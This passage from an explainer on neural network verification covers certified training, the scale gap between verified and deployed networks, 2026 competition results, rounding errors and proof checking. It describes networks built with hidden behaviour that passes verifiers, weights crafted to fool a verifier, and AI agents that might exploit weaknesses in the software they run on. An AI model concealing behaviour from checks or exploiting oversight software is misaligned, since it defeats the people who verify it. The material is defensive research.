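where a larger α favours proofs over accuracy. Another, SABR, propagates only a small box around an adversarial example. Such a loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst case, but this doesn't weaken the final proofs, because a complete verifier checks the finished network.

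Reported progress in this area comes partly from tuning. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained older methods with better settings and found that the advantage of newer ones dropped significantly. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) tuned each method for many balances between ordinary and certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. SABR generally did best where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP did best where guarantees were stronger. Recent gains were much smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially for larger regions.

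For CIFAR-10 at δ = 8/255, Lipschitz-based methods lead certified training of ReLU networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves this setting out of its comparison because Lipschitz-based methods have been "the unquestioned state-of-the-art" there. These methods limit how fast a network's outputs can change as its inputs change, so a large enough margin proves robustness without a search through ReLU phases.

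## How far were the verified networks from real deep learning systems?

VGG-16, a standard image classifier from 2014, has about 10,400 times as many parameters as one of the aircraft networks that Reluplex verified, and about 45,000 times as many ReLUs. AI2 and ERAN handled much larger networks than Reluplex, but they can fail to prove true properties. By 2026, verifiers could prove properties of VGG-16, although some of these properties allow only one pixel to change. By then, the largest language models had reached a trillion parameters.

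### The largest network each tool handled

The table lists the largest networks on which the tools' own developers reported proofs. GPUPoly, the version of ERAN for graphics processors, has its own row because it came two years later.

| Tool | Task | Neurons | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, 2017 | Aircraft advisories | 300 | 13,305 | 5 | Safety rules over wide regions | yes |
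| Planet, 2017 | MNIST digits | 1,341 | about 500 | 784 | Limited noise can't turn one 3 into a 4 | yes |
| AI2, 2018 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 53,000 | about 113,000 | 3,072 | Robustness to brightening | no |
| ERAN (DeepZ), 2018 | MNIST digits | 88,500 | about 11 million | 784 | Local robustness, δ = 0.1 | no |
| ERAN (GPUPoly), 2020 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 967,000 | – | 3,072 | Local robustness, δ = 8/255 | no |

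The neuron counts aren't directly comparable. AI2's count includes pooling units. Planet's network is the smallest in the table for a complete verifier, because only 66 of its 1,341 nodes have more than one phase.

The complete verifier MIPVerify also reached 107,496 ReLUs in this period, but on a network that classified only 27% of images correctly.

### Networks in ordinary use

Four well-known networks illustrate what "deep learning" meant at the time. AlexNet won a major image recognition contest in 2012 and set off the wave of interest in deep learning. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 later became standard image classifiers. The Transformer was designed for translation, and today's language models are based on its architecture. The last two columns divide each network's size by that of an aircraft network.

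| Network | Parameters | ReLUs | Parameter ratio | ReLU ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 60 million | about 650,000 | 4,500 | 2,200 |
| VGG-16, 2014 | 138 million | 13.6 million | 10,400 | 45,200 |
| ResNet-50, 2015 | 25.6 million | 9.1 million | 1,900 | 30,300 |
| Transformer (large version), 2017 | 213 million | 24,576 per token | 16,000 | 82 per token |

The three image classifiers each take 150,528 input values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), about 30,000 times as many as an aircraft network.

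The number of ReLUs in the Transformer depends on the length of the text because the network repeats the same computation for every token (a word or part of a word). Translating a 25-token sentence into another of the same length takes about 1.2 million ReLUs. The Transformer also multiplies computed values together, which linear constraints can't express, so Reluplex could not have encoded it exactly at any size.

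The count for VGG-16 follows from its layout, in which each block applies two or three convolutions and a pooling layer then halves the width and height of the result.

| Part of VGG-16 | Layers | Values per layer | ReLUs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 2 | 224 × 224 × 64 | 6,422,528 | 38,720 |
| Block 2 | 2 | 112 × 112 × 128 | 3,211,264 | 221,440 |
| Block 3 | 3 | 56 × 56 × 256 | 2,408,448 | 1,475,328 |
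| Block 4 | 3 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 1,204,224 | 5,899,776 |
| Block 5 | 3 | 14 × 14 × 512 | 301,056 | 7,079,424 |
| Fully connected | 2 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 119,545,856 |
| Output | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 4,097,000 |
| Total | 16 | | 13,555,712 | 138,357,544 |

Nearly half of VGG-16's ReLUs are in block 1, which has only 0.03% of the parameters. The fully connected layers have most of the parameters but hardly any ReLUs, which is why the two ratios for VGG-16 differ so much. For a verifier, the ReLU ratio is more relevant to the number of cases, and the parameter ratio to the memory needed to store the network. The pooling layers add another 1.5 million units, each picking the largest of four values.

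The number of phase combinations has 91 digits for an aircraft network and about 4.1 million digits for VGG-16. These counts are a poor guide to how long a proof would take, but they are too large for any method that relies on listing every combination.

AI2 narrowed the gap considerably. VGG-16 has about 260 times as many ReLUs as AI2's largest network has neurons. The factor is about 150 for DeepZ and 14 for GPUPoly. But AI2's proofs covered only changes to bright pixels, and DeepZ and GPUPoly depended on networks trained to be easy to verify. These networks also had only ten classes, while VGG-16 has 1,000.

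### What developers said about scale

Kuper, Katz and colleagues, a group that included four of the five people behind Reluplex, wrote in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) that the state of the art was "limited to small systems". They described earlier work with SMT solvers as limited to "toy-sized networks of fewer than ten neurons", and said that practical use would require verifying networks with thousands of neurons or more. Even a network of 10,000 ReLUs would have been less than a thousandth the size of VGG-16.

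Two years later, Wu and colleagues wrote that such tools still handled "several orders of magnitude fewer" nodes than many real applications have.

However, small networks can be useful, and small size was an advantage for the aircraft networks. Katz and colleagues explain that the developers replaced an initial single network with the 45 networks to make lookups faster. According to Kuper and colleagues, this choice had nothing to do with verification but made each network easier to verify.

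They suggest designing other systems in the same way. A developer could accept a smaller network with somewhat lower accuracy, remove unneeded weights, or store the weights with fewer digits. In their early experiments, networks with many narrow layers were generally easier for the solver than networks with a few wide ones. This advice suits a controller with a handful of sensor readings better than a system that recognises objects in photographs.

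### DLV and the search through VGG-16

One verification tool of the time, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), ran on VGG-16. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) introduced the tool and tested it on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The MNIST network had 600,810 parameters, the CIFAR-10 network had 1,250,858, and VGG-16 had 138,357,544.

DLV makes the problem manageable by trying a finite set of changes. It starts with the image or a hidden layer and selects the values furthest from that layer's average. It moves these values up or down in fixed steps, searching for a combination that changes the label. If it finds one, it works backwards to construct a matching image. If not, it repeats the search in the next layer, with steps chosen to cover the changes already considered.

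The result applies to the points between the steps only under the assumption that the steps are "minimal", meaning that no point within a step has a label different from the labels at both ends. Huang and colleagues prove that an exhaustive search with minimal steps is conclusive for the whole region, but they say that computing such steps is not practical.

The DLV paper's first example shows how the tool's search can miss points with a different label. A small network with two inputs separates points above a curve from points below it. DLV checks a square that extends by 1 in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11). It tries the centre and eight points around it, and all nine have the same label, but the square also contains points with the other label. DLV finds one only when it repeats the search in the first hidden layer, where its steps happen to be finer.

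For VGG-16, DLV examined at most 20,000 of the 3,211,264 values in the second layer, or 0.6%. It found that changing 6,346 of them made the network classify one street sign as a birdhouse. It found no change of label for another street sign and reported the network safe, but that result covers only the steps DLV tested on a small part of one layer.

Katz and colleagues doubted DLV's "safe" answers, and Huang and colleagues doubted that Reluplex could scale from 300 ReLUs to practical networks. Huang and colleagues reported that their own MNIST network had 630,016 ReLUs, which looks far too high. Two convolutions with 32 filters each and a hidden layer of 128 units account for exactly 600,810 parameters, and such a network has 40,192 ReLUs, still 134 times as many as an aircraft network.

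DLV was more useful for finding errors, because an adversarial example is an error regardless of how the program found it. On the CIFAR-10 network, the search took between a few seconds and 20 minutes per image.

### The aircraft networks in 2026

The field's annual competition measures progress well because it runs all the tools on similar hardware with fixed time limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 queries, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them, or 94%.

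The aircraft networks are now among the easier problems. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, which makes 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) answered all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

The first 45 queries in the published results appear to test property 1 on each of the networks. PyRAT took less than three seconds per query, excluding startup time, while Reluplex had averaged 2 hours and 40 minutes per proof. PyRAT had a graphics processor available, but hardware alone can't account for a speedup of several thousand times.

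About half of the queries don't need a search. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then bound propagation, with no case splits, answered 92 of the 186.

Tools can now solve larger artificial problems too. One benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as networks with up to 700 ReLUs, using parts based on those in the Reluplex paper's hardness proof. Four tools gave the right answer for all 100 networks, with a time limit of about 100 seconds per network. These examples are evidently too small or too easily structured to be hard for current tools.

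### Image classifiers and transformers in 2026

The competition also includes networks much closer to those in ordinary use. The table shows the most queries that any one tool answered.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Most answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks | 13,305 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
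| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 178 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 200 |

In 2017, no verification tool could prove properties of a network as large as VGG-16. α,β-CROWN has since proved all 18 VGG-16 properties, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each, with time limits averaging 20 minutes per query.

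Some of the properties let a single pixel change, though, and others let all 150,528 input values change. Ladner and colleagues don't report how many queries are of each kind or how much the values may change.

Changing a single pixel leaves most of VGG-16's ReLUs unchanged. Each convolution combines values only from a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, so the change spreads slowly. It reaches 576 of the 3.2 million ReLUs in the first layer and, after all the convolutions and pooling layers, at most about 420,000 in the whole network, or 3%. The rest keep the values they had for the original image, so a verifier doesn't need to consider their phases. All 18 proofs are progress, but they don't mean that VGG-16 is as easy to verify as an aircraft network over a wide range of flight conditions.

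The image generators are a closer match for the aircraft networks because they also have five inputs. Four inputs describe the surroundings and one gives the distance to a vehicle. One part of the network produces a camera image from these inputs, and another part estimates the distance from that image. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the input distance. Two tools answered 20 of the 21 queries. The largest of these networks has 5,000 times as many parameters as an aircraft network, but each query covers only small ranges of the inputs.

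The robustness of ordinary image classifiers remains harder to verify. The best result on the CIFAR-100 networks was 80%, although the benchmark's designers had removed the images that simple bound propagation could handle. Another benchmark uses six networks trained with state-of-the-art certified training. When its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries on them, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 (5%) timed out. He chose 60 queries for the competition, including many of the hardest, and the best tool solved 38 of them.

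These networks are much more accurate than early verified ones. One of them classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it both correct and robust on 66% of all images at δ = 2/255. MIPVerify's network for the same δ classified about 61% correctly and was robust on about half.

The competition's two vision transformers split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Their designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible, and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The larger network has about 76,000 parameters, roughly 2,800 times fewer than the large Transformer of 2017. The networks classify around 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the queries allow each pixel value to change by at most 1/255.

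A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, while the next best, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT's total is somewhat uncertain because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all queries with known counterexamples, so false proofs could easily go unnoticed. On other benchmarks, the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers for being wrong or lacking a valid counterexample.

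### A verifier written by AI

Vibecheck came second in both of the competition's tracks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. Vibecheck combines established methods, including zonotopes, bound propagation and mixed integer programming, with a branch-and-bound search on the graphics processor that they describe as "maybe new".

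Vibecheck answered 3,108 queries in the main track, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, whose methods go back to 2018. It received no penalties, while α,β-CROWN received one. Building a competitive verifier has evidently become much quicker. But Vibecheck still has the usual limits, as it answered 111 of the 200 transformer queries and 33 of the 60 from the certified training benchmark.

### The memory of a graphics processor

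Most of the leading tools run on graphics processors (GPUs), so they are limited by GPU memory, which Reluplex was not. The GPU that most entrants chose in 2026 has 24 GB. Standard bound propagation must fit both the network's weights and the matrices of coefficients it builds, working back from the output to the input, into that memory. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 GB for its weights alone.

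In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) tried to ease this limit by dividing the work between two GPUs. They adapted two methods already used to train large models.

Tensor parallelism divides the weights and coefficient matrices among the GPUs. On a network with a very wide layer, it cut peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. But on deeper networks, it replaces some bounds with plain intervals to avoid constant communication between the GPUs. On a network with six layers of 256 units, this moved the final bounds by up to 792, which would make them useless for most proofs.

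Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the storage of the weights. Each GPU stores half, and the GPUs briefly combine the halves when a layer needs them. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on fully connected networks with layers of 4,096 or 8,192 units.

Dividing the weights made almost no difference in complete verification, which is the more important finding. DeepPoly gives the lower bound of each unstable ReLU a slope of 0 or 1, but α,β-CROWN optimizes this slope. It stores separate slopes for different subproblems and output conditions, and a GPU is fast only if it handles many subproblems at once.

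For the MNIST network with six layers of 256 units, the weights take 1.5 MB, while the slopes for 4,096 subproblems at a time take about 1.5 GB. Dividing the weights between two GPUs raised peak memory slightly, from 1,537 to 1,541 MB per GPU. Handling 512 subproblems at a time reduced the peak to 212 MB, but smaller batches make less use of the GPU.

Verifying other architectures also takes far more memory than storing their weights. One of the small vision transformers has 0.3 MB of weights, and verifying it took 1,020 MB on each GPU. For a large CIFAR-100 residual network, the slopes alone took more than 4 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes between GPUs.

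VGG-16 has 13.6 million ReLUs, so storing one slope for each would take roughly 54 MB. If every ReLU were unstable and each of the 999 wrong labels needed its own set of slopes, the slopes would take about 54 GB, more than twice the memory of the competition's GPU. Queries that change only a few pixels avoid this problem because they leave most ReLUs stable.

### Has the gap closed?

Verified networks are now much closer in size to the deep learning systems of 2017, but the systems in use have also grown. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a language model with one trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. The table compares it with networks from the 2026 competition.

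| Network | Parameters | How many times larger Mistral Large 4 is |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 7,200 |
| Largest image generator | 68 million | 15,000 |
| Largest CIFAR-100 residual network | 3.8 million | 260,000 |
| Larger vision transformer | 76,000 | 13 million |
| Aircraft network | 13,305 | 75 million |

In 2017, the large Transformer was 16,000 times the size of an aircraft network. The ratio between the largest model and the largest verified network has roughly halved since then, if proofs about VGG-16 count even when only a few pixels can change. For image classifiers where the whole image can change slightly, a more representative ratio is 260,000, about 16 times the 2017 figure. The gap is widest for transformers, the most important architecture for language models.

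Memory alone rules out applying the current methods directly to such a model. At four bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take 4,000 GB, so just storing them would require 167 of the competition's GPUs, not counting the memory needed to compute bounds.

The competition's chatbot benchmark shows how tools can verify a small network that uses a large model's output. A language model first converts a sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A network with 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters then determines, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. Two tools answered all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs cover only the small network and take the language model's output as given.

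## What does a successful proof leave unproved?

All the proofs described so far concern networks that compute with real numbers. Computers round, and rounding affects both the verifier and the network it checks. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so the result is 0. If the computer subtracts 2⁵³ before adding 1, the result is 1. In single precision, which keeps 24 digits, the same happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

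### Rounding inside the verifier

Each of the many pivots in a Reluplex search can add a small error to the equations. Exact fractions would avoid this, but Katz and colleagues estimate that they are usually at least ten times slower, so the team used double precision and had Reluplex check the error after every 5,000 pivots. The program puts the current values of the non-basic variables into the original equations, recalculates the basic variables and measures how far these have drifted. If the differences add up to more than 10⁻⁶, it returns to the original equations and rebuilds the current ones with a much shorter series of pivots. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds.

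Katz and colleagues state that this technique "does not guarantee soundness". The check covers the current values but not the bounds that Reluplex has already derived from slightly inaccurate equations. If such a bound fixes a ReLU in the wrong phase, the search could skip the part of the region that contains a counterexample and return UNSAT.

Planet's only protection against rounding error is a fixed margin of 0.0001. It treats one value as smaller than another only if the difference is at least that large. The margin is generous for one operation, since a single rounding in double precision produces an error of 0.0001 only for numbers near a trillion. But nothing in Planet limits the error that builds up over a whole linear program. Ehlers considers the margin sufficient for the networks in the experiments, whose weights were well behaved. Planet's answers also agreed with those of Yices,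 which uses exact arithmetic.

DeepZ accounts for rounding at every step. It stores each coefficient of a zonotope as an interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. If a ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 2, for example, the slope of its band is 2/3, which has no finite binary form, so DeepZ keeps the nearest representable numbers on either side. It also adds an error term because the order of additions can change a sum. Singh and colleagues therefore describe DeepZ as sound for floating-point arithmetic, which nearly all neural networks use.

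### Rounding in the deployed network

A proof that is correct for a network computed with exact real numbers can fail for the program that runs it, because the program rounds. Jia and Rinard (2020) demonstrated this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to resist attacks and used MIPVerify to verify their robustness around chosen images. They then found images inside the verified regions that the running network classified differently. They found such images for several standard ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Each way has its own rounding errors, so each needs its own search for failures. MIPVerify's solver also rounds, so errors in the solver and in the running network may both have contributed.

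Jia and Rinard chose images for which robustness barely held. Somewhere in the region around such an image, the two highest scores are almost equal, and a tiny rounding error can reverse their order. Rounding is much less likely to matter if the scores stay well apart. A developer could require the correct class's score to exceed the others by some margin, but Jia and Rinard warn that such fixes give no guarantee against an attacker unless the verifier also accounts for rounding.

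An attacker who supplies the network has more ways to make a verifier give wrong results. Jia and Rinard designed weights that did this to CROWN, an incomplete verifier. According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited numerical problems in the optimiser that a verifier relies on.

Szász and colleagues argue that even bounds like DeepZ's don't protect a deployed network, though they accept that such bounds are correct for the real-number network. For example, a verifier that computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 in that order doesn't need to round, so its interval contains only the true answer, 1. If the deployed network adds 2⁵³ and 1 first, it loses the 1 to rounding and gets 0, which is outside the interval. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

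Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular precision or order of operations. The real-number versions are harmless, and every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour. Exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because it would prove the harmless version safe. The attacker must control the network and know where it will run, so the attack matters most to someone who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier because it comes with a proof.

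The direct remedy is to verify the code that actually runs, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. None proved more than the 76 properties that ESBMC proved correctly in one setup. In that setup, ESBMC also produced 86 correct counterexamples and made no mistakes, but it ran out of time or memory on the other 750 tasks. Another verifier, PeSCo, reported between 10 and 27 false properties as proved, depending on the setup.

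A developer can also avoid floating-point numbers. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks, which use numbers with only a few possible values. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on rounding error.

### Proofs that another program can check

Users of a verifier don't have to trust its search if it also writes down a proof. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added this feature to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. One of their examples is the network

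y = ReLU(−2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂))

with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The query is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof splits on the phases of the two ReLUs and gives a contradiction for each case.

| Inner ReLU | Outer ReLU | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | either | x₁ − x₂ would have to be at most 0, but it is at least 1 |
| active | inactive | y would have to be at least 0.25, but it is 0 |
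| active | active | −2(x₁ − x₂) would have to be at least 0, but it is at most −2 |

A real proof usually expresses a contradiction as a list of multipliers, like the ones PICID extracts its conflicts from. A small program called a checker confirms that the multipliers lead to an impossible result and that the cases cover every phase.

Isac and colleagues ran the new version on four properties of all 45 aircraft networks. It returned UNSAT for 113 of the 180 queries, and the checker accepted the full proof for 97 of them. The other 16 proofs contained 77 faulty cases, out of 1.46 million in the whole experiment. An exact SMT solver confirmed that all 77 were impossible, in less than 20 seconds each. So in this experiment, numerical errors made some proofs faulty without making any of the answers wrong. Writing the proofs made Marabou only 5.7% slower on average, and checking them usually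 took considerably less time than the original search.

The proofs cover only the work after Marabou's preprocessing step, which simplifies the query. The experiment also ran without several of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds because the proof format didn't yet support them.

The checker might also contain mistakes, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that a checker is small enough to prove correct, whereas verifiers are usually too complex and heavily optimised. After doubts arose about rounding in the original C++ checker, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), they proved both the new checker and the mathematics behind it correct.

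Proofs that contain only fractions avoid rounding entirely. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the property

ReLU(x₁ − ¾) + ReLU(x₂ − ¾) ≤ ½.

The upper side of the triangle relaxation shows that the first term is at most x₁/4 and the second at most x₂/4, so the sum is at most ½. The sum reaches ½ when both inputs are 1, which leaves no room for numerical error. A checker that uses fractions can confirm the limit exactly.

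Different verifiers need different kinds of proof, and *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) distinguishes four. A search like Planet's has to show that no combination of phases is possible, while a tool like AI2 would have to supply the shapes it pushes through the network. Either proof is still about a network that computes with real numbers.

### Planted counterexamples

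Most verifiers do not produce such proofs, so developers usually look for errors by comparing the answers of different tools. This works poorly on hard problems, because when one tool reports a proof and no other tool can solve the query, there is no second answer to check it against. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query in a vision transformer benchmark. The organisers later found its results unsound and traced the fault to its use of an external solver.

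Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created queries with known counterexamples for *SoundnessBench*. They trained small networks to misclassify a chosen point near the edge of each input region while resisting attacks everywhere else. They then ran much stronger attacks and kept only the counterexamples that those attacks missed. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, so a verifier that claims to prove any of the 206 corresponding properties has made an error.

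Two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each reported ten of these false properties as proved when they split on activation phases. All ten involved networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each small patch of values with its mean. A bug in a library that both tools use caused the errors. The library's code was written for patches that neither overlap nor leave gaps, and it gave wrong bounds without warning for any others. Its developers have fixed the bug.

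The 2023 version of Marabou did worse, with 29 false proofs on tanh networks and vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, although neither supported the vision transformers.

No tool gave a false proof on the fully connected ReLU networks or the ordinary convolutional ones, which most resemble the networks of 2017. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the tools left most queries about these networks unanswered. The benchmark's false proofs also show that ordinary programming errors can matter as much as rounding. An error shared by two tools is especially dangerous because their results then seem to confirm each other.

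### Borderline counterexamples

A counterexample is easier to check than a proof, but rounding can also make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier editions of the annual competition accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the limits in a query. For example, a network that computes |x|, with x between −1 and 1, can't output 1.00005 or more, so the correct answer to a query for such an output is UNSAT. But if the rules allow an input to exceed its limits by 0.0001, then x = 1.0001 counts as a counterexample, and both SAT and UNSAT are acceptable answers.

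Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. A counterexample's input must now meet its limits exactly. The organisers run the network on this input in a fixed version of a standard program and check the output. If the output also meets the conditions exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof loses 150 points, compared with the 10 points earned for a correct answer.

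If the output misses the conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but its answer doesn't count against another tool's proof. In the |x| example, x = 1 gives an output of 1, which is 0.00005 too low. A tool that reports this input and a tool that answers UNSAT both earn 10 points.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the program that decides the outcome also rounds its calculations. The rule also depends on some tool finding a counterexample, so a false proof still earns points if no tool refutes it.

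### Images have no full specification

Even a correct proof may establish much less than a user wants. Local robustness requires only that the label stay the same under small changes to one image, so a network that labels every image a 3 satisfies it.

The property also doesn't cover images outside the chosen region, which is small compared with ordinary variation. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel changes many pixels along the edges of its strokes by far more than 0.1, so the shifted image is outside the region for δ = 0.1. If a verifier proves a network robust on 97 of 100 randomly chosen test images, the network is probably robust on a similar share of new images from the same source. But that is a statistical estimate, like any test result, and it doesn't identify which new images are safe.

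A stronger guarantee would need a definition of the images that belong to each class, just as a condition like "if the picture shows a dog" would need a definition of dog pictures. Even for digits, Ehlers notes how hard it is to state what separates a 2 from a 7 in every common style of handwriting. "Pedestrian" is harder to define, since it covers people of any height, in any clothing and light, perhaps half hidden behind a parked car.

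Instead, Ehlers recommends safety cases, which describe particular conditions under which the right output is known. For a self-driving car, engineers could define a simplified model of how obstacles look and require the network to detect everything that fits the model. Ehlers acknowledges that this falls short of proving correct behaviour in all cases, the usual aim of formal methods.

One of Planet's experiments covered a more realistic set of changes than a box around an image. To imitate stains on scanned paper, Ehlers let the noise differ by at most 0.05 between neighbouring pixels but did not limit the noise itself. Large areas could therefore become much darker or lighter as long as the change was gradual. Pixels near the border stayed fixed. Planet proved in about nine minutes that no such stain could make the network classify one particular image of a 3 as a 4.

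### The aircraft networks have one

The aircraft networks avoid this problem because their inputs are physical quantities. A condition such as "the intruder is straight ahead and between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" translates directly into limits on an angle and a distance, and a proof then covers every situation within those limits. The requirement can still be wrong, as it was for property 2, but engineers can write it down and discuss it.

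A proof about one network does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Property 3 forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network that advises a weak left turn satisfies the property whether or not the turn prevents a collision. If the two aircraft are 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at a combined 900 feet per second, they will meet in two seconds, and in that time a weak turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees.

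To prove that the aircraft avoid each other, engineers would also need a model of how both aircraft move, how quickly the turn begins and how accurate the sensors are. The proof would have to follow the system over time, since each advisory affects which of the 45 networks gives the next one. Katz and colleagues cite earlier work that looked for situations in which the lookup-table version could not lead to a collision. They suggest combining that work with Reluplex to verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

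*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) traces the main challenges of verifying AI to the three things formal verification needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. The 2017 tools had a nearly perfect model of the system, since they had access to every weight, but they reduced the environment to a set of limits on the inputs.

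Ordinary software runs in an environment that is easier to describe than a robot's. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers have mathematically checked against a full specification. Such proofs assume a fixed and known machine, but a robot acts in surroundings its designers only partly know.

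### Can proof make advanced AI safe?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that developers write a safety specification and a world model, which describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier would then show that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is accurate.

The proposal's main advantage is that the verifier can check a system's output instead of the system. A language model with a trillion parameters is far too large for the tools in this field, but a program that it writes may be short enough to verify. It then doesn't matter how developers trained the model or whether anyone understands its inner workings. Formal proofs are often hard to produce even for fairly simple programs, so the proposal also allows weaker guarantees, such as a proven limit on the probability of failure.

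*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (early 2025) names two critiques as the most substantive: Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

The critics' best argument is about the world model: physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and that data is rarely available outside a laboratory. Hatfield-Dodds says that one proposal for proofs about biology would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and points out that the function of much human RNA is still unknown.

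Dickson also wrote that most advocates believe they can effectively guarantee failure rates of 0% for complex systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that this misrepresents the proposal, because a specification can include probabilities of harm and the aim is a measurable level of risk. This answers the charge of promising perfection but not the objection to the world model, because if the model leaves out a way for harm to occur, the calculated probability is wrong too.

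The objection is strongest for systems that deal with people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) says the approach is meant for AI that may be unsafe to interact with directly because it could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone would write a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that rules out exploiting it.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that a fixed formal system can't verify some individual cases, however much computing power it has, because they contain more information than the system can handle. This limit could matter for the much broader claims that a proof of safe AI would involve. It doesn't affect proofs of linear properties of ReLU networks, because a complete verifier with exact arithmetic eventually settles every such query.

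The two sides agree most about ordinary software. In another comment on the 2025 reply, a critic called it "risible" to claim that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. The respondent conceded that much of the plan was undeveloped, but defended the part about using AI to make software more secure. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

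*AI Security Priorities* (2026) takes up this narrower goal, recommending proofs for the software that AI systems are trained and run on, because AI agents may act in ways that people can't fully monitor and may try to exploit weaknesses in that software. A proof can rule out a whole class of weaknesses at once, while a patch fixes only one. Such proofs used to require a lot of expert work, but AI coding agents could make them practical for many more programs. The proofs would limit what an agent can do to the systems around it, but they wouldn't establish that it makes good decisions within those limits.
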